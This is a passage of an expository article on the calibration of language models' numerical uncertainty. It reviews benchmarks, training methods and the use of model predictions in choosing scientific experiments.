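
The last two columns have a correlation of 0.95, although the model never changes its interval. When the true value is small, dividing by it inflates the figures in both columns.

The models in the benchmark probably adjust their intervals somewhat, but this measure can't show how much. A better measure would correlate the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound with the ratio between the true value and the model's median estimate, which the prompt also requests. A model that always gave the same interval would then show no correlation.

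### Statistics unlikely to be in the training text

Another way to test uncertainty is to vary how likely a model is to have seen the answer. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) uses 178 statistics computed from three datasets on US health, job postings and company funding. Some are simple averages, such as the mean weight of US adults, which may have been published many times. Others describe groups defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Statistics for a group that narrow may never have been published, but a model can still reason towards them from related facts.

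The models answered with a probability distribution, and Renda and colleagues compared its mean with an estimate from a few random records. o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the job statistics. They summarise the models' knowledge as roughly equivalent to five records.

If the stated distributions were normal and calibrated, 80% of true values would lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. For company funding, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80%, so their standard deviations were less than half as large as they should have been. For health and jobs, two were enough. Larger stated uncertainty was a good sign of larger errors for health, but not a reliable one for jobs or funding. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature or the reasoning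 effort made little difference.

If the topic and unit were held fixed, the number of conditions would be a natural measure of how far a statistic is from published facts. Comparing widths and coverage for zero, one, two and three conditions would directly test whether models widen their uncertainty as a statistic becomes more obscure. This would require a larger sample, since the benchmark has only 19 unconditional averages, 14 of them about health.

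In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked newer models 400 questions about similar statistics and found much lower coverage. The models' 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and reasoning effort. Coverage was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20% for GPT-5.2. Some errors were systematic. For health questions whose answer was a percentage, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%.

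The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the low coverage. At least one prompt asked for an estimate and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey result, that phrase normally describes sampling error alone, which is small in a large survey. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow interval even if it was very unsure of the percentage. OpenEstimate's prompt is less ambiguous because it specifies that the uncertainty should concern the population figure.

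More reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't consistently improve coverage. But in QuantSightBench, more effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%. The models in that experiment received background information for each question, so they had more to reason about than models recalling a health statistic.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with a conformal method that multiplies each interval's width instead of adding a fixed amount. This brought coverage near 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. They describe the correction as widening the intervals two to five times. In their formula, however, the multiplier applies to the full original width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide. An original interval of 30% to 40% around an estimate of 35% would become 15% to 55% with a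 multiplier of 2, and 0% to 85% with a multiplier of 5, because percentages can't go below 0.

### Confidence when only the difficulty changes

In all of these tests, harder questions also differ from easier ones in subject. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with LifeEval, which asks one kind of question at different levels of difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. Unlike in the usual test, the researchers set the interval's width and the model gives the confidence level.

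The 11 models stated an average probability of 34.2% for the 1-year range, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two ranges, when it should have risen by 82. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

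The average hides large differences between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the achievable accuracy, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all:

| Model | Average confidence | Average actual probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
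| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

The first three are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 across the study's five reasoning models and 0.48 across the other six. All the models made similarly good guesses, so they differed mostly in how well they judged their own accuracy. The reasoning models may have recalled the life tables or estimated the probabilities step by step, which wouldn't be possible for a quantity without well-known statistics.

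Stating a probability may also be easier than constructing an interval. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for the probability that each of their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, while guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place on a particular day could answer. Yet the same model's 90% intervals in QuantSightBench covered only 74% of true values.

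The two sets of questions are very different, so the format may not be the cause. An easy check would be to take a model's 90% intervals for a set of forecasts and ask it, in a fresh conversation, how likely each one is to contain the true value. If it gives 74%, the difficulty lies in choosing the bounds.

### Separating magnitude from familiarity

A clean test of magnitude would change only the size of the number. The simplest way to do this is to ask the same question in different units, such as euros, thousands of euros and millions of euros. The bounds should be the same after conversion, so coverage and relative width should not change. If coverage drops when the answer has more digits, the model has trouble with large numbers themselves, and rewording the question may be enough to fix it.

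A second comparison would hold magnitude fixed and vary familiarity, for instance by pairing national populations with rarely published quantities of the same size. For models with public training data, researchers could measure familiarity by counting how often a figure, or a closely related one, appears in that data. Together, the two comparisons would show whether unfamiliar quantities are harder to estimate at every size or only when they are large.

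The researchers would group questions by a number available in advance, such as the last published figure, to avoid selection bias. They would exclude very small counts and measure interval widths as ratios. None of this requires a new kind of model or much computation.

### The spread of a model's own answers

A user can ask a model for the same number many times and measure how much the answers vary, instead of asking for an interval. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether this spread is already present in a model's internal activity before it generates the first digit. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and collected 100 answers for each. They trained small neural networks as probes to predict the distribution of the answers from the activity in the model's last eight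 layers.

Ordinary training would have concentrated on the largest numbers, so the probe predicts the order of magnitude first and the scaled value second. A version trained to predict single values, such as the mean of the model's answers, got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On artificial sequences, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's answers.

This is coverage of the model's own answers, not of the truth. If a model gives the same wrong number 100 times, a perfect probe will return a very narrow interval around that number. The result shows that a user could estimate the model's spread without generating many answers, but it doesn't show whether that spread is wide enough for unfamiliar quantities.

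The probe also had to extrapolate, and its intervals didn't widen enough. Piskorz and colleagues tested it on sequences from 31 real datasets, with values from about 0.001 to 10 trillion:

| Training data for the probe | Coverage of 90% intervals on real sequences |
|---|---|
| Other sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Other real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial sequences only | 67.7% |

The artificial sequences had values up to 10,000 in size, and the researchers suspect that the drop is mainly due to the wide range of magnitudes in the real data. A probe meant to detect uncertainty can therefore become overconfident outside its training data.

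### Training models to give better distributions

Most of the intervals above come from models without specific training for this task. Ordinary training on numerical answers can remove useful spread. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If training penalises the squared error of each answer, the best strategy is to answer 5 every time, which gives no spread but has an expected penalty of 25, compared with 50 for an equal mixture of 0s and 10s. The CRPS scores the whole set of answers together. Under it, the penalty is 5 for always answering 5 and 2.5 for the equal mixture, so training favours the mixture.

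*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. After training with it, the standard deviation of a model's answers tracked its errors better than after ordinary fine-tuning or training with a squared-error reward, which is an improvement on the ranking test. The paper measures the coverage of 90% intervals only after separately recalibrating the variance, so the coverage results don't show that training alone makes the spread the right size.

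*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) estimates confidence using the critic, a second network that some forms of reinforcement learning train to predict the reward an answer will receive. If the reward falls as the numerical error grows, the critic's prediction can serve as a confidence score when the model is in use. Like the confidence heads of the protein models, the critic learns from errors on training questions and may predict errors poorly on unfamiliar ones. The reward also depends on the absolute error, so an error of 1,000 counts the same whether the true value is 2,000 or 2 million, unless developers rescale the answers.

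*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards based on proper scores for yes-or-no forecasts. All of them reduced both the Brier score and the calibration error on 965 held-out questions. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest also using their logarithmic interval score as a reward. This would directly penalise intervals that are too narrow for large quantities, but the model would learn appropriate widths only for the kinds of question in its training set.

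For numerical questions, the LEAP forecasting system sets the width of the uncertainty with a fixed table instead of relying on the language model's stated confidence. The model gives only an estimate for each piece of evidence, and the table assigns the uncertainty according to recorded properties of that evidence, which a user can check.

LEAP also discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from a prior based on past data, on the assumption that it reflects a mistake such as a wrong unit or an outdated figure. This is sensible for ordinary forecasts, since confusing thousands with millions could ruin an average, but it could also remove correct evidence of an unprecedented change. In March 2020, weekly claims for unemployment benefits in the United States rose from under 300,000 to more than 3 million. A filter with a prior based on the previous few years would have rejected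 an accurate estimate of the new figure and left the forecast close to the usual level.

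## Predicting the results of experiments not yet run

A researcher who chooses one experiment over another relies on a forecast of the results, even if nobody writes it down. Language models can now make such forecasts too. The results are less likely to appear in training text than the answers to the estimation questions in the previous section, because researchers design experiments to find out something new. A wrong forecast can also waste months of a laboratory's work.

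### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 questions are based on studies that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and what the researchers measured, and the model has to predict the outcome. One question is how far the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts in 16 minutes. The models had no web access, so they could not look up the results.

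A separate group of experts answered the same questions. The percentages given for their degrees and fields are consistent with 39 people, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, and the totals imply that one expert answered each question. The researchers matched questions to each expert's field, but not always closely. For example, the backgrounds listed for the particle physics questions include zoology.

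The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right and the experts about 20%. Background facts selected by specialists raised the models' scores by about 3 percentage points and the experts' by less than 1. Scores also depended heavily on the type of question. These are the results without background facts:

| Type of question | Number | Experts correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
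| Multiple choice | 162 | 27% | 20–36% |
| Free text | 131 | 22% | 11–22% |
| Numerical | 112 | 9% | 8–16% |

The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so guessing would score roughly 25% to 33% on those with one correct option. The experts scored about the same, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored somewhat higher.

### What a score of 9% on numerical questions means

On the numerical questions, experts and models gave a single number, which counted as correct if it fell within a set range. Where the original study reported no error, the range was often the published value plus or minus 10%. Other ranges were much wider. For a question about the response time of a light-sensitive electrode, the range was 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so its upper limit was 21 times its lower limit.

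The experts answered 10 of the 112 questions correctly, and the best models about 18. With so few correct answers, this is only weak evidence that the models were better.

A low score here doesn't imply overconfidence. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, about 12% of the forecasts will fall within 10% of the true value, similar to the actual scores. That forecaster's 90% intervals would still be perfectly calibrated if they extended by a factor of 3.1 in each direction. SciPredict didn't collect intervals, so it can't show whether the models would have made them wide enough. It did collect ratings, which allow a ranking test.

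### Ratings of confidence and predictability

Experts and models rated each question from 1 to 5 in several ways. Confidence is how sure they were of their answer. Feasibility is how predictable they thought the result was without running the experiment. The table shows the share of correct answers at each rating, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Rating | Experts, by their own confidence | Experts, by their own feasibility rating | Claude Opus 4.5, by its own feasibility rating | Claude Opus 4.5, by the experts' feasibility rating |
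|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% (50) | 3% (65) | 5% (10) | 12% (65) |
| 2 | 13% (96) | 6% (135) | 21% (207) | 19% (135) |
| 3 | 17% (92) | 12% (49) | none | 15% (49) |
| 4 | 29% (147) | 27% (107) | 28% (160) | 27% (107) |
| 5 | 30% (20) | 76% (49) | 14% (28) | 48% (49) |

The experts' feasibility ratings strongly predicted their accuracy. The experts correctly answered 37 of the 49 questions they rated most feasible, or 39 when given background facts, compared with 2 of the 65 they rated least feasible. Sehwag and colleagues contrast this with the models' accuracy, which they describe as about 20% whatever the rating.

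The contrast is less clear for confidence. The experts gave only 20 answers the highest confidence and got 6 of them right. They therefore had less than the highest confidence in at least 31 of their 37 correct answers to the "very feasible" questions. This is odd, because someone who considers a result very predictable should usually be confident in their prediction.

One possible reason is timing. In the paper's worked example, the expert answers the question, answers it again with background facts, and only then rates feasibility, so the rating comes after the expert has thought about the question twice. The models rated feasibility with each answer. Hindsight would produce the same pattern if the experts had seen the correct answer before rating feasibility, but the described procedure doesn't include that step.

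The models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as more feasible to predict. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 48% of the questions that experts rated most predictable, but only 14% of those it rated most predictable itself. The second group was small, with about 28 questions.

GPT-5.2's confidence ratings did carry some information, however, so the claim that the models' ratings carried none is too strong. GPT-5.2 was right on 8% of the roughly 83 questions where it rated its confidence 2, and on 24% of the 318 where it rated it 4. About 70 of the low-confidence questions were probably numerical, judging by its average confidence for each type of question. Question type alone would have produced accuracies of about 14% and 22%, so roughly half of the gap reflects some further ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

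Other models used little of the confidence scale. Qwen 3 235B gave its highest confidence to 312 of the 405 questions and got 17% of them right. A laboratory can't use ratings like these to decide which predictions to check.

### Scientists' error bars on physical constants

Scientists' long record of stating uncertainty about new results is less flattering than the feasibility ratings. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values of constants with later, more precise ones and found that the stated uncertainties had consistently been too small.

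The speed of light was one of these constants. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 km/s, give or take 4, and in 1941 he changed it to 299,776, with the same stated uncertainty. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his first estimate was off by less than its stated error and his second by about four times its stated error.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If the stated uncertainties were correct and errors followed a bell curve, two results would differ by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Disagreements that large were up to 100,000 times more common. The differences often came close to a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that about one comparison in eight would exceed five times its width parameter.

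These scientists had already done the experiment and were estimating only its error. They could measure random scatter by repeating the measurement, but an unknown flaw in the apparatus would shift every reading in the same direction, much like an error shared by all members of an ensemble. A forecast of an experiment not yet run has to allow for this kind of error and also for ignorance of the result.

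### Later models and biological hypotheses

Models released after SciPredict still gave poor probabilities for experimental results, but training improved them considerably. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol on hypotheses such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. For each one, the model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. It did not see the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

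Half of the hypotheses were true. The two models ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, with ROC AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because the models gave hypotheses too low a probability. In the sense used here, many of these answers were overconfident. A model that gives 10% to hypotheses that are true 40% of the time is too sure that they are false. If the models had ranked the hypotheses as well as they did and only kept their answers too close to 50%, they would have beaten a score of 0.25.

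The probabilities may be low because the models reasonably expect most drugs to have no effect on most genes. The original datasets are unbalanced, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that exactly half were true. A model with that expectation would therefore start with probabilities too low for this test. Telling the models to assume a 50% starting probability improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

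The researchers then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with rewards based on proper scores, and called the resulting models Ibis0. The most accurate version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82. Another version had a calibration error of 0.032. Rescaling an untrained model's probabilities with labelled examples gave nearly the same calibration, but rescaling can't improve the ranking.

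To test extrapolation, the researchers trained a version of the model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained version's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. The model stayed calibrated in the new area but largely lost its ability to rank hypotheses. A forecaster that loses the ability to tell cases apart can stay calibrated only if its probabilities move closer to the overall average, so this model's stated uncertainty probably widened by about the right amount on unfamiliar hypotheses. But half the hypotheses were true in each of the three areas, so the model could reuse the average it had learned. A new area in which 5% of hypotheses are true would be a harder test.

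Models also have to judge how much each new result should change their estimates. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified, measuring both in decibans (10 decibans multiply the odds by 10). All the models updated too much. When the original Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning updated by 10 decibans, the outcomes justified only 1.3, so it multiplied the odds by 10 when a factor of 1.35 was appropriate. The best Ibis0 version came close, with 8.9 decibans justified for every 10.

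### Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction

Errors in stated uncertainty are most harmful when researchers use predictions to choose what to make or test. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials similar to the model's training data and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. True values in both groups follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's errors are unrelated to the true values and have a standard deviation of 0.3 for the familiar candidates and 2 for the unfamiliar ones.

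The variance of the predictions is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Given a prediction, the expected true value is

expected true value = prediction × 1 / (1 + error variance)

which gives the following results:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 1.04 | 2.24 |
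| Highest prediction | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Expected true value of that candidate | 3.1 | 1.4 |

A laboratory that picks the highest prediction will almost always choose the unfamiliar candidate, which is worth less than half as much on average. This happens even if the model isn't biased towards unfamiliar candidates, because its errors on them are larger and picking the highest prediction selects for large positive errors.

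A longer shortlist doesn't help much. The ten highest predictions would nearly all belong to unfamiliar candidates with an average true value of about 1.2, while the ten familiar candidates with the highest predictions would average about 2.5. Even if only ten candidates were unfamiliar and 1,000 were familiar, the highest prediction would have about an even chance of belonging to an unfamiliar one.

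If the model's stated uncertainty is correct, the laboratory can apply the formula to every candidate before ranking them and will then choose the familiar one. If the stated uncertainty stays at 0.3 for both groups, the formula barely changes the top prediction, and the laboratory would expect 6.6 and get 1.4.

If the laboratory ranks candidates by raw prediction, the predictions have to move towards the average as well as carry wider intervals. Across all unfamiliar candidates, an interval of the prediction ± 3.3 contains 90% of the true values. For the top candidate, this interval runs from 3.9 to 10.5 and almost never contains the true value, because the laboratory selected that candidate for its unusually high prediction. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel moves its predictions towards the average far from its data, while a neural network that continues along a straight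 line doesn't.

The correction assumes that the true values of the unfamiliar candidates have a standard deviation of 1, which may be wrong. If it were 3, their top prediction would be about 11.7 and the expected true value 8.1, so the unfamiliar candidate would be a much better choice. A laboratory looking for a breakthrough might well believe that an unexplored group varies more. It can check this by measuring a random sample of unfamiliar candidates, but not by measuring familiar ones.

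Generating more candidates makes good uncertainty estimates more important. With an error of 2, the top prediction among 100 unfamiliar candidates is about 5.6, and that candidate's expected true value is 1.1. Among a million candidates, the figures are 10.9 and 2.2. The expected true value of the chosen candidate rises by about one unit, while the gap between its predicted and expected true values grows from 4.5 units to 8.7.

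### Search methods that use uncertainty

Researchers often let an algorithm alternate between predicting and testing. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes offline and online searches that use a surrogate, a model that predicts test results. In an offline search, the algorithm has only existing data and looks for the design with the best predicted result. It can settle on a "false optimum", a region that looks good only because the surrogate is wrong outside its data. In an online search, researchers test a few designs in each round and retrain the surrogate on the results.

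An online search has to balance designs with high predictions against designs with high uncertainty. A common rule is to test the design with the highest value of

prediction + κ × stated standard deviation

where a larger κ favours exploration. Suppose κ is 2. Design A lies in a well-tested region and has a prediction of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it scores 1.2. Design B lies in an untested region and has a prediction of 0.8. If its real standard deviation is 1, it should score 2.8 and the laboratory should test it. If the model states 0.1, it scores only 1.0 and the laboratory tests A.

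This mistake can last because testing A reveals nothing about B, so the model never receives the measurement that would show its uncertainty was too small. An online search corrects overly high predictions much more readily, because the laboratory tests those designs and finds that they perform worse than predicted. When a model understates its uncertainty, the search therefore tends to waste some tests on false optima and miss good designs with low predictions, but only the wasted tests are visible in the results.

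Han and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with Gaussian processes as surrogates on 29 standard test functions with 10, 30 and 100 inputs. TabPFN ranked designs significantly better in 52 of the 87 comparisons, and the Gaussian process did in 33. They were about equal on typical error, with 37 wins for TabPFN and 40 for the Gaussian process. Ranking matters more if the laboratory tests only the designs with the best predictions. The rule above also depends on the size of the uncertainty, which these comparisons don't measure.

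### Experiments chosen for their information

Sometimes the aim is to find out whether a hypothesis is true, not to find the best design. The most useful experiment is then the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a true-or-false hypothesis is 1 bit when its probability is 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. The expected information gain of an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy after its possible results. If a hypothesis starts at 50%, an experiment that will move it to either 90% or 10% has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, while one that will move it to either 60% or 40% has an expected gain of 0.03 bits.

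An experiment's expected information gain can't exceed the current entropy. If a model assigns a hypothesis a probability of 99%, only 0.08 bits of entropy remain, so further tests look nearly worthless. If the probability should have been 70%, the entropy would be 0.88 bits and a good test could be very valuable. A model that overreacts to evidence can instead overestimate the gain from barely relevant results.

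Igoe and colleagues tested this approach with 512 hypotheses from each of the three areas and a choice of 16 experiments for each hypothesis. Their method works as follows:

1. Ibis0 estimates the probability that a proposed experiment will have a positive result.
2. A second trained model generates one plausible positive result and one plausible negative result.
3. Ibis0 gives the probability of the main hypothesis after each of them.
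4. The method calculates the expected entropy and chooses the experiment that lowers it most.

The first experiment chosen this way provided 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when the researchers asked a model to choose, and 0.023 for a random choice. Asking Ibis0 to choose directly worked no better than asking the other models, and its better probabilities helped only when the method used them in the calculation.

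The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Ibis0 also measured how much information each method gained. Measured by the probability given to the correct conclusion, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. For drug effects, the best methods tied on information gain. The researchers also used existing results, which they revealed one at a time, and treated every experiment as needing the same resources, whereas in a laboratory an informative experiment might take a year and a less informative one an afternoon.

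### AI-assisted research and the limits of testing

Some AI systems already propose experiments that people then carry out. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Robin* that searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells in the retina clear away debris. Researchers tested its suggested drugs on cells, and the system analysed the results and suggested more. Several rounds of prediction and testing led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that increased the clearing of debris in the laboratory. This result doesn't show whether the drug helps patients.

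*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that reads papers and analyses data for hours before writing a report. Independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. The share was about 86% for statements based on data analysis but 58% for those that combined findings into an interpretation. A reader who gave every statement a 79% chance of being accurate would be overconfident about the interpretations, which often determine the next experiment.

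Systems that generate hundreds of ideas also need a way to filter them. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a given benchmark. It was right for 77% of test pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

If predictions and true scores follow bell curves, these rates correspond to correlations of about 0.75 and 0.34. The top idea out of 100 would then be 1.9 standard deviations better than average when ranked by the small model and 0.9 when ranked by GPT-5. Both figures are probably too high, because Mule and colleagues left pairs with similar scores out of the main test. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so it isn't clear whether the model would be less certain about a kind of idea it had never encountered.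 The lanmodulin designs described earlier show how a filter can fail when it measures something other than the desired result.

Testing already seems to be a bottleneck for many scientists. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom about their use of AI. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

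These are the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow without slowing research if most of the added hypotheses are poor. But a laboratory that can test ten ideas a month has to reject half of them when it receives 20, and 95% when it receives 200. Its progress then depends much more on whether the predictions and their uncertainties are reliable for unfamiliar ideas.

Such a laboratory could reserve one or two of its ten monthly tests for ideas drawn at random, half of them from unfamiliar areas. It would test fewer promising candidates each month, but after a year it would have between 12 and 24 results that its model had not selected. That is enough to detect intervals that are far too narrow, but not enough to detect a modest shortfall in coverage.
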